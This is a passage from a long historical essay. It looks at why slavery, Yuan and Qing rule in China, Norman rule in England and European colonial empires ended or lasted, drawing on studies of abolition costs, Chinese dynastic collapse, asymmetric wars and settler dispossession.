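| Naval, diplomatic and legal costs of suppression | 0.05 |
| Compensation to slaveholders | 0.09 |
| Customs revenue | 0.08 |
| Britain's own slave trade, including supplies to traders | 0.55 |
| Exports to West Africa | 0.17 |
| Exports to the British West Indies | 0.54 |
| Shipping of sugar | 0.23 |
| Higher sugar prices for British consumers | 0.24 |

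The rows add up to 1.95, but the paper gives a total of 1.78. Government spending on suppression and compensation was only 0.14 percent. About three quarters of the sum is business that British traders, shippers and exporters lost. Any such estimate depends on how much those trades would have grown without abolition, and on what else the same ships and money could have earned. The total also includes the cost of ending Britain's own slave trade and slavery, so it is misleading to call it what Britain spent on stopping other countries.

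Brown thinks that opposing slavery required almost no sacrifice from most petitioners, since the effects were overseas. But in 1789, 769 Sheffield cutlers petitioned against the slave trade even though they expected to lose exports to Africa. The British were willing to pay for their principles only up to a point. The tax on foreign sugar cost British consumers at least £5 million a year from 1835 to 1846, and then Parliament removed it.

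Parliament also debated whether to end the naval patrols. Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) reports that Gwee and Tan studied MPs' votes on the question and found that ideology was the main influence on support for the patrols. This finding also fits Kaufmann and Pape's account, because an MP with strong principles may have owed his seat to voters who shared them.

### Where the owners had more power

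Hardly any British voters owned slaves. Slaveholders controlled the colonial assemblies, but Parliament could overrule them. The slaveholders also relied on British troops to put down revolts, so they could not easily declare independence as the Americans had done. Compensation gave them a further reason to accept abolition.

In the United States, slaveholders dominated some state governments, and Congress had no power to abolish slavery in those states. Ending it nationally required a constitutional amendment, which three quarters of the states had to approve. If all fifteen slave states in 1860 had refused, an amendment would have needed the approval of 45 free states, and there were only 18. Fifteen states could block an amendment even today, when there are fifty. Kaufmann and Pape conclude that only war could defeat American slaveholders.

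Buying out American slaveholders would also have been much harder. The 1860 census counted nearly four million slaves, almost five times as many as Britain had freed. When President Abraham Lincoln offered federal money for gradual emancipation in 1862, the slave states that had stayed in the Union turned it down. Eleven others had seceded after his election because they feared for slavery's future under a president who opposed its spread. Roughly 180,000 black soldiers, many of them former slaves, helped the Union win the civil war that followed. The Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery in 1865, but it was ratified only because several of the defeated states, under new governments, approved it.

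Brazil's slaveholders had great influence over the national government, and foreign pressure weakened them before domestic opponents could. In 1850 British warships entered Brazilian harbours and burned slave ships, and Brazil began to enforce a ban on imports. Slavery itself lasted another 38 years. In 1887 so many slaves left the coffee plantations of São Paulo that the police could not bring them back. Army officers petitioned the princess regent not to make soldiers hunt runaways, and many planters freed their remaining slaves, hoping they would stay for the harvest. Parliament abolished slavery in May 1888 without paying the owners, who by then had much less to defend because so many slaves had fled.

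### Whether slavery might have survived

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), William MacAskill argues that abolition was contingent, meaning it might never have happened, or not for a very long time. Slavery was profitable when the British attacked it, and machines were not about to take over much of the work slaves did, such as domestic service. Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union later brought back forced labour on a huge scale. MacAskill also thinks that abolition essentially happened in a single wave, so nobody can compare it with an independent case. He concludes that slavery could still have been legal and widespread today.

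MacAskill relies heavily on Brown, whose own position is more limited. Brown told 80,000 Hours that an organized movement was unlikely to appear, but that once it existed, success became far more likely because abolitionists could keep trying until they had a favourable government. Wyman-McCarthy adds that MacAskill stresses activists' choices, while Brown stresses the unusual situation after the American war. If Brown is right, individual campaigners were easier to replace than MacAskill's account suggests. Brown thinks Britain might still have had an antislavery movement if Clarkson had died of smallpox at six, though it would have developed differently.

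Brown agrees with MacAskill that Britain's influence was decisive abroad, and says that no country abolished slavery independently of British example or force. That second claim is too strong, since France abolished slavery in 1794, before Britain had banned even the slave trade.

MacAskill leaves such revolts aside. Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)* quotes a passage in which he acknowledges that a full history of abolition would include resistance by slaves, but says he is interested in the parts that are hard to explain. Slaves had obvious reasons to resist, so they would have gone on resisting even if nobody in London had founded an abolition committee. Owners would have continued to need soldiers, and any war or political crisis could have given the slaves another chance. But their revolts nearly always failed, so their continued resistance does not show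 that slavery would have ended anyway.

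## The fall of the Mongol and Manchu dynasties in China

A small people that conquers a large one and settles among it eventually needs soldiers from the people it rules, because it has no distant empire to send troops against a revolt, as slaveholders in the Americas usually did. This happened twice in China. The Mongols, who reigned as the Yuan dynasty, held the whole country by 1279 and lost it in 1368. The Manchus, a people from the northeast who reigned as the Qing dynasty, took Beijing in 1644 and gave up the throne in 1912. Both dynasties armed large numbers of Chinese, so their histories offer a test of whether arming the ruled brings down such regimes.

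### Rule by about one percent

Guan, Palma and Wu (2024), in *The rise and fall of paper money in Yuan China, 1260–1368*, put the population under Yuan rule in 1294 at about 14 million households, or 63 to 70 million people. Nobody knows how many of them were Mongols, but a common rough estimate is one million, or about 1.5 percent.

To estimate the number of Manchus, Rhoads (2000), in *Manchus & Han*, counts everyone who belonged to the Eight Banners, the hereditary military organization that conquered China for the Qing, including its Mongol and Chinese units. He estimates that the banners had about 300,000 soldiers in the late 19th century, and twenty banner people, including wives, children and unemployed men, for every soldier. That makes six million people, slightly more than 1 percent of the population. The ratio comes mainly from records in the northeast, but critics of the dynasty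 at the time gave a similar total of five million.

The Yuan had hereditary military households. It ranked its subjects in four groups: Mongols, then western and central Asians, then northern Chinese, then southern Chinese, whom it had conquered last. Chinese officials did much of the work of local government under overseers who were usually Mongols.

The Qing kept half its banner soldiers in Beijing and spread the rest across the empire. Fewer than 40,000 were stationed in China proper outside the province around the capital. In most garrison cities they lived with their families in a separate walled quarter. They could not marry Han (the Chinese majority) or go into trade. Han magistrates governed Han civilians, while banner officers governed banner people, who received lighter punishments. In one case from the early 19th century, a Manchu who had accidentally killed a boy received a whipping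 and sixty days in a wooden collar. A Han would have received a hundred blows with a heavy rod and exile for life.

Both dynasties relied partly on Chinese troops from the start. Northern Chinese troops helped the Mongols conquer the south. The Qing had a separate Han force, the Army of the Green Standard, and the historian Zheng Tianting claimed that by 1673 the dynasty could use only this army because the banners could hardly fight. Rhoads suspects that Chinese historians have exaggerated how fast the banners declined. But even if they declined more slowly, the Qing depended on Han soldiers for well over a century before it fell.

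### How the Yuan lost China

The Yuan was the first government to make paper money the only legal currency. At first people could exchange its notes for silver, but this became unreliable after 1276 and ended in 1310. Guan and colleagues found revenue and spending figures for three years, all of which show a deficit. In 1311 the government spent 18 million *ding*, its unit of account, and collected only 4 million. Yet prices rose by less than 2 percent a year between 1290 and 1340, so the dynasty survived for a long time with weak finances. Prices then at least doubled between 1346 and 1355, and after 1356 people refused the notes.

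The court was unstable too. Nine emperors took the throne between 1294 and 1333, and rivals murdered several of them. New emperors bought the support of Mongol nobles with lavish grants. Observers at the time said these grants and natural disasters led the government to print too much money.

Guan and colleagues tested that explanation with yearly data for 1260 to 1355, controlling for population and the reigning emperor. A 1 percent increase in the number of civil wars was associated with about 0.3 percent more money printed, while grants and disasters had no clear relationship with the face value of new notes. This correlation doesn't rule out that inflation also caused unrest. But the government's largest note issues, which rose from 20 million to 50 million ding a year, came after the great revolt began in 1351. The currency's collapse therefore looks more like a result of the revolt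 than its original cause.

The revolt against Mongol rule began beside the Yellow River, which had burst its dykes in 1344. In 1351 the chancellor, Toghto, conscripted about 150,000 labourers to dig it a new channel. Members of a religious sect that expected a saviour recruited among the workers and rebelled, becoming known as the Red Turbans. The overall frequency of disasters does not explain the revolt's timing, since it peaked around 1325. Epidemics appear more often in the records from 1350, but Chinese sources of the time do not mention the Black Death, so its part in the dynasty's fall is uncertain.

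Toghto had put down much of the revolt by the end of 1354 and was besieging a rebel stronghold when his enemies at court persuaded the emperor, Toghon Temür, to dismiss him. Much of his army dispersed. The court then had to depend on regional commanders, who raised their own troops and fought one another as well as the rebels.

Zhu Yuanzhang, a peasant orphaned by the famine and epidemic of 1344, joined the Red Turbans in 1352. He captured Nanjing four years later and spent most of the next decade fighting other Chinese rebels for control of the Yangzi valley. In 1368 he proclaimed the Ming dynasty and sent an army north. The Yuan emperor, Toghon Temür, fled from Beijing to the steppe before it arrived. His successors continued to call themselves emperors of the Yuan in the Mongol homeland, which the Ming could not rule, and in 1449 a Mongol army captured a Ming emperor.

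The Yuan's arming of Chinese subjects explains little of its defeat. Zhu took over some militias that had formed to fight the rebels, but most of his army had never served the Yuan. The power gap was small enough for rebels to raise their own armies, with weapons much like the government's. Mongol cavalry was also less useful among the rivers and rice fields of the south. Quarrels at court probably did more damage, because they broke up the one government army that seemed able to win.

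### Why Han armies saved the Qing

The Qing survived a much larger revolt. Hong Xiuquan, a Han who had repeatedly failed the civil service examinations, came to believe he was the younger brother of Jesus. His followers, the Taiping, began fighting the government in the southern province of Guangxi in 1850. They captured Nanjing in 1853 and killed most of the city's Manchus. The war lasted until 1864 and killed perhaps 20 million people or more.

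Neither the banners nor the Green Standard could defeat the Taiping, so the court let Han officials raise armies in their own provinces. Zeng Guofan, a scholar from Hunan, had his officers recruit men they knew personally and paid them partly from new local taxes. His troops took Nanjing in 1864. Han commanders then led the strongest armies in China and could have turned on the dynasty, but Zeng disbanded most of his force.

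The historian Ping-ti Ho (1998) argues in *In Defense of Sinicization* that by ruling according to Confucian teaching, the Manchus won the loyalty of the educated Han who later saved them. The policy must have helped, but these men had other reasons to fight. The Taiping wanted to abolish the Confucian examinations and redistribute land, which threatened the careers and property of the provincial elite no matter who was emperor.

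### How far the Manchus had assimilated

Ho's argument belongs to a long dispute about whether the Manchus had become Chinese. According to Rawski (2012), the idea that China assimilated all its conquerors allowed historians to fit periods of foreign rule into a continuous story of the Chinese nation. In 1996 she had urged historians to pay more attention to the empire's ties with the non-Han peoples of Inner Asia. Ho replied that she had set up a false choice, since the Manchus could rule China by Chinese methods and still have other relationships and identities. The dispute continued in *Zhong Han's Critique of the New Qing History* (Wong, 2021), which praises a 2018 Chinese book as a "judicious rebuttal" of Rawski and four other American historians.

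Much of this debate concerns how the court governed, but Rhoads studied the banner people themselves. He disputes the historian Mary Wright's claim that the law had removed most barriers between Manchus and Han by 1865. An edict of that year allowed banner people to leave their garrisons, take up other work and register as civilians. But Rhoads finds no evidence that many did so, and concludes that nobody carried out the edict.

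Rhoads has the better evidence on how ordinary Manchus lived, and it is compatible with much of what Ho says about government. In Guangzhou, for example, the Manchus had adopted Chinese but not joined the local community, and they spoke the northern dialect rather than Cantonese. They were also still entitled to different treatment in court and in official appointments. Between 1862 and 1894, banner people won 5.4 percent of the highest examination degrees, about five times their share of the population.

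These privileges became dangerous after foreign armies occupied Beijing in 1900 and many young Han concluded that the dynasty could not defend the country. In his 1903 pamphlet *The Revolutionary Army*, the student Zou Rong recalled Manchu massacres of 1645 and called for annihilating all five million Manchus. Wright considered such propaganda groundless. Rhoads answers that many of the complaints about segregation and privilege were accurate, though the conclusion Zou drew from them was vicious.

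In 1907, after a revolutionary killed a Manchu governor, the empress dowager Cixi promised to reduce the differences between Manchus and Han, but most of those differences remained four years later. In May 1911 the regent, Zaifeng, formed a cabinet in which Manchus, many of them imperial princes, held most of the posts. This alienated Han reformers who had wanted a constitutional monarchy and might otherwise have defended the throne.

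### The mutiny and the bargain of 1911–12

By 1911, most of China's best soldiers were Han. Only two of the seven divisions that the court controlled directly were mainly Manchu. After Japan defeated China in 1895, the government had built up New Armies with modern rifles, artillery and foreign-style training. Han soldiers thus got modern weapons from their own rulers, while many colonized peoples elsewhere had to buy or capture them.

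Revolutionaries had secretly recruited many soldiers of the New Army at Wuchang, a city on the Yangzi. On 9 October 1911 one of their bombs went off by accident, and the police found membership lists. The soldiers on those lists now risked execution whether or not they revolted, so they mutinied the next night. Most of the province's New Army joined them, and within two days they held all three cities that make up modern Wuhan.

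Zaifeng sent Han troops against the revolutionaries and kept the mainly Manchu divisions to protect Beijing. The first trains covered more than 600 miles in only about forty hours. By 21 October the government's forces were ready to attack, but they waited six days, during which the revolution spread to three more provinces. Rhoads thinks the Manchu commander may have been too cautious. His officers may also have delayed on purpose, because many were protégés of Yuan Shikai, the general who had organized the northern divisions before Zaifeng dismissed him in 1909.

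On 27 October Zaifeng gave Yuan command of all forces in the province, and the attack began that day. Within a week, Han soldiers had recaptured Hankou, one of the three cities, for the Manchu emperor. The naval commander believed they could take the other two, but Yuan ordered a halt. He said his men needed rest, though he was also negotiating with the court for more power. Even a quick victory might have come too late, because Taiyuan, much closer to Beijing, had already fallen, and officers camped east of the capital were demanding a constitution.

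Yuan became prime minister in November and retook a second city. This strengthened his position with both sides, because he could threaten the revolutionaries with his army and the court with a revolution that only he seemed able to stop. The revolutionaries had chosen Sun Yat-sen as provisional president of a republic, but he offered to give the post to Yuan if the emperor abdicated. In late January, more than forty northern commanders called for a republic, and a revolutionary assassinated Liangbi, a leading Manchu opponent of abdication.

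The six-year-old emperor, Puyi, abdicated on 12 February 1912. The republic let him keep his title and promised him a large yearly allowance, and he lived in the palace until a later government expelled him in 1924. Ordinary Manchus had less protection. Some garrisons survived the revolution almost unharmed, but in other cities revolutionaries hunted down and killed the Manchu inhabitants.

The Qing could fall in this way only because it had armed Han soldiers. Without them, though, it would probably have lost to the Taiping fifty years earlier, since its banner troops were too few and too weak. Han soldiers had also been in the army since the 17th century, so their presence cannot explain why the dynasty fell in 1911. The difference was that the provincial elite, which had raised armies for the dynasty in the 1850s, now largely abandoned it. Officers could also take their men over to a rival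 government. Defecting soldiers would decide many later uprisings too.

### The Normans in England

One people's rule over another can end without the conquerors leaving or losing power. William, Duke of Normandy, conquered England in 1066. The Normans and other continental settlers who followed him were probably 1 percent or less of a population of about two million, though estimates of their number are uncertain. They took nearly all the great estates. When the English rebelled, William devastated much of the north, and the English did not mount another large revolt after about 1071.

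Norman rule also began with legal distinctions. If someone was murdered and the local people could not produce the killer, they had to pay a fine unless they could prove that the victim was English rather than Norman. But no law prevented Normans from marrying English people, and the new lords lived on estates scattered across the country. By the late 1170s the king's treasurer, Richard FitzNigel, wrote that the two peoples had intermarried so much that one could scarcely tell them apart, at least among free men. In 1204 the English king lost Normandy, and most lords with land on both sides of the Channel had to choose which side to keep.

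The Norman kings also armed the English. When many Norman barons rebelled against William II in 1088, he appealed to his English subjects, who helped him keep his throne. Arming their subjects strengthened the Norman kings, as it later strengthened the Qing against the Taiping. The English later had less reason to turn against their rulers because the two groups had merged, whereas the Qing kept the Manchus visibly separate for more than 250 years.

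Even so, the great estates never returned to the English families that had held them before 1066. By the 13th century most of the lords thought of themselves as English, but their tenants still owed them rent and labour.

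## How colonized peoples closed the military gap

Unlike the Han soldiers of 1911, most peoples Europeans conquered in the 19th century had to find modern weapons for themselves. A few caught up with their rulers militarily. Many more became independent without coming close, so better weapons can explain only part of the end of the colonial empires.

### The gap at its widest

On 2 September 1898, an Anglo-Egyptian army under Herbert Kitchener fought the army of the Khalifa, the ruler of Sudan, at Omdurman on the Nile. According to British Battles' *Battle of Omdurman*, Kitchener had 25,800 men, 44 guns and 20 Maxim machine guns, and ten steamers carrying another 36 guns and 24 Maxims. The Khalifa had perhaps 50,000 men, mostly armed with spears, swords and outdated rifles, and they attacked across open ground. EBSCO's *Battle of Omdurman* gives about 10,000 Sudanese casualties, against 48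 dead and 434 wounded in Kitchener's army. Many histories give about 10,000 as the number of Sudanese dead alone.

Kitchener's firepower came from recent inventions. Armies widely adopted breech-loading rifles only in the 1860s, and a soldier could reload them quickly and hit a target almost half a mile away. The Maxim gun dated from the 1880s. World History Encyclopedia's *Battle of Omdurman* explains that cordite, a new propellant, gave off so little smoke that a line of riflemen could still see after the first few rounds.

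But the army first had to get there, so Kitchener's engineers built a railway across the desert. Winston Churchill's *The River War* (1899) puts the railway at about half the cost of the campaign. Elsewhere in Africa, disease had been a greater obstacle than distance. A British expedition up the Niger in 1841 lost about a third of its European members, mostly to fever. In 1854 another expedition went up the river by steamer. Its members took quinine every day, and none of the Europeans died of disease.

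In *Power over Peoples*, the historian Headrick treats steam, medicine and weaponry as the main technical advantages of 19th-century imperialism. A review in Connections quotes him calling them "necessary but not sufficient". He argues that superior technology could still fail because it works only in particular environments and because the society under attack may respond in ways the invader did not expect.

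In *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?* (2015), the economic historian Philip Hoffman explains Europe's lead in weapons by comparing European war to a tournament. Suppose two rulers compete for a prize worth *P*, and each one's chance of winning equals his share of their combined military effort. If a unit of effort costs them *c*₁ and *c*₂, their combined effort will be *P*/(*c*₁ + *c*₂). With a prize of 120 and costs of 1 and 2, their combined effort is 40 units. If better tax collection and cheaper credit halve both costs, it rises to 80. European rulers prized victory highly and could raise money cheaply, so they fought often, and gunsmiths and commanders learned from each war. China's emperors spent much of their effort on fighting nomads, against whom early guns were less useful.

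Hoffman's tournament also suggests how the gap could close. States that competed so hard with one another had reasons to arm one another's enemies.

### Ethiopia's rifles

Italy tried to make Ethiopia a protectorate in the 1890s. European governments had agreed at Brussels in 1890 to restrict the sale of modern guns in much of Africa, but the Ethiopian emperor, Menelik II, could still buy them. France and Russia did not want Italy to succeed, and Italy itself had supplied many rifles when it still hoped to control him.

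At Adwa on 1 March 1896, around 100,000 Ethiopians, most of them with firearms, met fewer than 18,000 Italian and Eritrean troops and killed roughly 6,000 of them. Italy recognized Ethiopia's independence that October. Menelik's rifles helped him win, but so did his larger army and the Italian columns' loss of contact with one another overnight. The Khalifa also outnumbered his opponents two years later, but because he lacked comparable weapons, his larger army only suffered greater losses.

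A people that buys its weapons abroad can fall behind again whenever its enemy's industry produces something new. Ethiopia's rifles were not enough when Italy invaded again in 1935, this time with aircraft and poison gas, and took the capital within eight months. Ethiopian fighters held out in the countryside, but the Italians left only in 1941, when Britain, by then at war with Italy, sent an army.

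Colonized peoples also learned to fight by serving in their rulers' armies. More than two thirds of Kitchener's men at Omdurman were Egyptian or Sudanese. By 1945 the Indian Army had about 2.5 million men, all volunteers. Britain armed and trained Malayan communists to fight the Japanese, then fought them from 1948 to 1960. Britain won that war, so weapons and training were not enough to defeat a colonial power.

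### From guerrilla war to Dien Bien Phu

Colonized people who could not match an empire's firepower could still avoid facing it. The Chinese communist leader Mao Zedong taught his followers to retreat when a stronger enemy advanced, harass it when it halted and attack when it tired. Guerrillas had fought like this for centuries, but Mao turned it into a doctrine that others could copy, and his victory in 1949 gave them a reason to. Arreguín-Toft (2001), in *How the Weak Win Wars*, lists the Viet Minh, the communist-led movement fighting France in Vietnam, among those who copied it.

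Guerrillas need somewhere to hide and a population willing to feed them and pass on information. They also leave their families and farms within the enemy's reach. In Mao's plan, guerrilla fighting was a way to survive until the rebels could build a regular army. In 1951, the Viet Minh tried to move to open battle too early, and French artillery and napalm killed thousands of them near Hanoi.

Mao's victory gave the Viet Minh a friendly state across the border. China trained their troops and sent them howitzers, many of them American guns captured from the Chinese Nationalists or in Korea. In November 1953, French paratroopers occupied the remote valley of Dien Bien Phu, hoping to lure the Viet Minh into a battle that French guns and aircraft would win. Viet Minh soldiers and porters dragged the howitzers over the mountains and dug them into the slopes above the valley. The bombardment began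 on 13 March 1954. The French artillery commander, who had promised to silence any enemy gun, killed himself within days.

Shells closed the airstrip by the end of March, anti-aircraft fire made it hard to drop supplies, and the garrison fell on 7 May. The United States was by then paying for most of France's war. Some American planners suggested using atomic bombs to save the garrison, but President Dwight Eisenhower did not intervene.

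At Dien Bien Phu, France lost less than a tenth of the troops fighting on its side in Indochina, so it could have continued the war. But a new prime minister, Pierre Mendès France, took office in June promising peace within a month, and France agreed in July to leave northern Vietnam. The Viet Minh had matched French artillery at Dien Bien Phu when French politicians no longer wanted to pay for the war. Without Chinese guns, the Viet Minh would probably have had to wait much longer for a victory, though they might still have outlasted France.

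### Why strong powers began to lose

Vietnam fits a wider trend of weaker sides winning wars more often over time, especially after 1950. Arreguín-Toft studied about 170 wars since 1800 in which one side was far stronger, and found that the weaker side won nearly 30 percent of them. He measured strength by multiplying a state's population by the size of its armed forces, halved the stronger side's total because strong states have commitments elsewhere, and included a war if the ratio was still at least five to one. By this measure, the United States and its allies outweighed North Vietnam by 53 to 1 in 1965.

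He explains this by how the two sides' strategies interact. A direct strategy aims to destroy the enemy's forces, while an indirect one aims to break the enemy's will, through guerrilla war by the weak or attacks on civilians by the strong. When both sides used the same approach, the strong won 76 percent of the time. When their approaches differed, the weak won 63 percent. Wars of the second kind also lasted longer, 4.9 years on average against 2.7, which gave the stronger side's public or elite more time to lose patience. And they became more common:

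| Period | Wars | Share with opposite approaches |
|---|---|---|
| 1800–1849 | 34 | 5.9% |
| 1850–1899 | 69 | 10.1% |
| 1900–1949 | 31 | 16.1% |
| 1950–1998 | 36 | 22.2% |

These percentages correspond to only 22 wars with opposite approaches in two centuries, eight of them after 1950. The growth in their share is also too small to explain much of the decline in the strong side's success. If the strong had always won 76 percent of same-approach wars and 37 percent of opposite-approach wars, the increase in the opposite-approach share from 5.9 to 22.2 percent would have lowered their overall success rate only from about 74 to 67 percent.

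Arreguín-Toft acknowledges that many records of colonial wars lack troop numbers or the strategies used. When a war went through several phases, he usually classified it by the last one. He counts Britain as having matched the Boers' approach in the South African War because, in its last phase, Britain fought guerrillas with concentration camps. As many as 28,000 Boer women and children died in the camps.

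Lyall and Wilson (2009), in *Rage Against the Machines*, add that his study mixes different kinds of war and does not control for differences such as terrain or type of government. They compiled data on 286 insurgencies from 1800 to 2005, each with at least 1,000 battle deaths and rebels who fought as guerrillas. Great powers won 81 percent of these wars before the First World War and 40 percent afterward. Other states' win rate fell from 80 to 33 percent.

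Lyall and Wilson argue that motor vehicles made armies worse at fighting guerrillas. A 19th-century army bought or stole its food from local people, so its soldiers got to know the population. Modern troops get fuel and rations from far away and often patrol in vehicles, so they know less about the people around them. They find it harder to tell guerrillas from bystanders, and they make enemies by punishing the wrong people.

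To test this, Lyall and Wilson counted soldiers per armoured vehicle in each state's army the year before a war. From 1918 on, being in the most mechanized quarter of armies rather than the least was associated with a 50 percent lower chance of victory, with a plausible range of 7 to 89 percent. After 1945, states that used more than 25 helicopters won 4 of 32 wars, while the others won 41 of 103. This comparison is weaker evidence because governments may send helicopters to wars that are already going badly.

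Lyall and Wilson also compared two American divisions in northern Iraq in 2003–04. The 101st Air Assault Division had about 68 soldiers per vehicle and sent out 200 to 250 patrols a day, mostly on foot. The 4th Infantry Division had ten soldiers per vehicle. Its task force was larger but averaged 169 patrols a day, mostly in vehicles, and gathered less information. But the 4th was responsible for Saddam Hussein's home area, and Lyall and Wilson call the comparison suggestive rather than definitive.

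Later research raises doubts about the mechanism. Mehrl (2023), in *Rage and the Machines*, found no relationship between mechanization and the number of civilians killed from 1989 to 2016, though mechanized armies should kill more civilians if they struggle to identify their enemies. Van Wie and Jacob Walden studied American and British units in Iraq and concluded that an army's equipment matters only in combination with how commanders use it. MacDonald (2013), in *Retribution Must Succeed Rebellion*, rejects explanations based on how armies are organized or how deadly or motivated the rebels are, and looks for the causes in the colonial setting of the earlier wars.

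Two other findings by Lyall and Wilson may matter more for the end of empire. From 1918 on, governments were 87 percent less likely to defeat rebels who had both foreign aid and a refuge across a border than rebels who had neither. Some patrons surely chose rebels who already looked likely to win, but the Viet Minh show how much a refuge and a supplier could strengthen a rebellion. Being a foreign occupier made no measurable difference to a government's chance of victory before 1918, but reduced it by 59 percent after that. This fits the view that nationalism had by then made more people willing to fight foreign rule.

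### Making rule cost more than it yields

Neither study offers much evidence about the colonies that became independent without a guerrilla war, including India, by far the largest. Colonized people can end foreign rule without winning battles if they can make governing them unprofitable. Suppose a colony brings in 10 million pounds a year and costs 4 million to hold. Strikes, boycotts or ambushes that raise the cost to 12 million give the empire a reason to leave even if it can still win every battle.

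Britain relied on Indians to govern India. By the end of British rule, the top civil service had only about 500 British members in a country of some 400 million people. The Indian National Congress, led by Mohandas Gandhi, organized campaigns in which people gave up government posts, refused to pay taxes and broke selected laws. These campaigns made India harder to govern but did not end British rule. When Congress demanded in 1942 that Britain leave at once, the government jailed tens of thousands of people and used more than fifty battalions to regain control, largely within weeks.

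The Second World War made India harder for Britain to hold. Britain had paid for Indian troops and supplies partly on credit, and by 1945 it owed India about £1.3 billion. In February 1946, thousands of sailors in the Royal Indian Navy mutinied. Britain could no longer rely on Indian forces, and it was bringing its own soldiers home. The viceroy, Archibald Wavell, warned London that year that Britain could not govern India for more than about another eighteen months. Britain left in August 1947 and divided the country into India and Pakistan, amid massacres that killed hundreds of thousands of people or more.

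The damage of the Second World War probably explains why so many colonies became free so soon afterwards, but the empires also had to face people who had become much harder to govern. Britain and France had also ended the First World War deep in debt, and their empires then grew to their greatest size. Both economies were growing well again by the late 1950s, when Britain and France were preparing to leave most of Africa. Portugal stayed neutral in the Second World War and held its African colonies until 1974, when army officers tired of fighting there overthrew the government in Lisbon.

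American pressure could be decisive, but it was inconsistent. In December 1948 the Netherlands captured the capital of the Indonesian republic and most of its leaders. Guerrillas fought on, and the United States, which was paying for much of Dutch reconstruction, threatened to cut off aid. The Dutch gave up sovereignty a year later. Indonesia's republican leaders had recently crushed a communist revolt, which helped their case in Washington. The Viet Minh were communists, and the United States helped fund France's war against them.

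The Soviet Union armed some independence movements and attacked colonialism at the United Nations, while keeping control of eastern Europe. Its rivalry with the United States also gave Western governments a reason to leave their colonies early, before nationalist movements turned to Moscow. Malaya became independent in 1957, and its government declared the war against the communists over in 1960. The promise of independence had taken away much of the communists' appeal.

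Making a colony harder to hold, unlike matching the ruler's weapons, works only if the ruler can withdraw and is unwilling to destroy the population. Withdrawal is much harder where many of the ruler's own citizens have settled, as in Algeria. Russia faced guerrillas in the Caucasus from 1830 to 1859 and beat them by cutting down the forests of Chechnya, then shelling their mountain strongholds. Gandhi's followers relied on a government that would usually jail them rather than kill them, though Indian Army soldiers under a British officer had shot hundreds of unarmed people at Amritsar in 1919.

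India's independence owed more to noncooperation and Britain's loss of reliable Indian forces than to any narrowing of the gap in weapons. Weapons mattered much more in northern Vietnam, where China supplied artillery. Across the colonial world, the rising costs of empire freed far more people than military victories like Adwa did.

### The American nuclear monopoly

The American monopoly on the atomic bomb was one of the largest military leads of the 20th century, but it lasted only four years. The United States tested its first bomb in July 1945 and dropped two on Japan that August. The Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949, a close copy of an American design that spies had passed to Moscow. American intelligence had thought the first Soviet test would most likely come in mid-1953.

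In 1946 the United States proposed putting atomic energy under an international authority and giving up its own bombs once controls were in place. The Soviet government refused because it would have had to accept inspection while the Americans still had their weapons. Some Americans then argued for attacking the Soviet Union, or threatening to, before it could build a bomb. President Harry Truman did neither, even after the Soviets blockaded West Berlin in 1948.

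Moral objections to such an attack were one reason, but the lead was also less useful than it looked. In mid-1947 the United States had about thirteen bombs, none of them assembled. It could not count on destroying Soviet industry with so few, and the Soviet army might have overrun western Europe in response. By the time the American arsenal was large enough to make a first strike more plausible, the Soviet Union had a bomb too.

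## Indigenous dispossession in settler colonies

Britain relied on Indian clerks, soldiers and taxes to govern India, and its officials went home when it could no longer count on them. Settlers in North America and Australia needed much less from the people they ruled, and most of the settlers had no other home. Indigenous peoples there have regained some land and some powers of government, but they have not regained control of any of these countries as a whole.

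### Colonies that wanted land

The Australian historian Patrick Wolfe attributed the difference to what the colonizers wanted. In colonies like India, a few Europeans lived off the work and taxes of a large native population, so they needed that population to survive and, to some extent, to cooperate. In settler colonies, Europeans wanted the land itself to live on, so native people could gain little by refusing to work. When Georgia's planters demanded the Cherokee's land in the 1820s, they already had slaves to farm it.

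Wolfe wrote in 1998 that "settler invasion is a structure, not an event", which Veracini (2017) counts among the field's founding statements in *Decolonizing Settler Colonialism*. He meant that dispossession continues after the fighting stops. Settlers set up courts, land registries and schools that keep the land in their hands, and their descendants benefit without having to conquer anyone. Wolfe called the aim the elimination of the native, which included killing, expulsion and policies that left people alive but ended their existence as separate peoples, such as dividing their shared land into private plots. The United States began dividing many reservations this way in 1887, and historians usually estimate that tribes lost about 90 million acres. Wolfe thought settler societies were exceptionally "resistant to regime change" (quoted on the teaching website Global Social Theory).

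Wolfe's contrast is too sharp if it is meant to describe every settler colony at all times. Fur traders in North America relied on native trappers for two centuries. In *The Settler Complex*, Wolfe himself discussed how much settlers depended on other people's work, and noted that the land they seized already had crops, orchards and other improvements.

Cattle stations in northern Australia also relied on Aboriginal labour, often in exchange for little more than rations. In 1966 about 200 Gurindji workers and their families walked off one station, Wave Hill, and in 1975 the government leased them part of it. The strike supports Wolfe's reasoning, since the workers had some leverage because the stations needed their labour. That leverage did not last, because once employers had to pay equal wages, from 1968, many replaced their Aboriginal workers with machinery or white stockmen.

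Davies (2023) finds problems throughout Wolfe's "logic of elimination" and sees no analytical value in the frequent claim that the whole modern world is a settler world. Calling an invasion a structure also doesn't explain why the structure lasted. The sizes of the settler and Indigenous populations are a better starting point for explaining that.

### How settlers became the majority

Smallpox, measles and influenza had circulated in Europe, Asia and Africa for centuries but were new to the Americas and Australia. Disease had destroyed a European army in Saint-Domingue, but in temperate North America and Australia it mostly killed the people Europeans were trying to displace. War, hunger and forced relocation made the epidemics deadlier.

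Estimates of the native population of what is now the contiguous United States before 1492 range from under 2 million to more than 5 million. The 1900 census counted about 237,000. Deliberate killing caused some of the decline. In California the native population fell from perhaps 150,000 in 1846 to about 30,000 in the early 1870s, as settlers and militias killed thousands and disease and starvation killed many more. After the Indian Removal Act of 1830, the government also expelled most of the native nations still living east of the Mississippi, whose land settlers wanted. About 16,000 Cherokee went west, and a common estimate is that 4,000 died. Meanwhile the country's total population grew from 5 million in 1800 to 76 million in 1900, through high birth rates and the arrival of some 19 million immigrants.

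Australia had between 300,000 and a million Aboriginal people when the British landed in 1788, and probably fewer than 100,000 in the early 20th century. Smallpox may have killed half of those living around Sydney in 1789. Researchers at the University of Newcastle in New South Wales have documented more than 400 frontier massacres, in which colonists killed over 10,000 Aboriginal people. The settler population was about 440,000 in 1851. A gold rush brought it to more than 1.1 million within ten years, and it reached 3.8 million by 1901.

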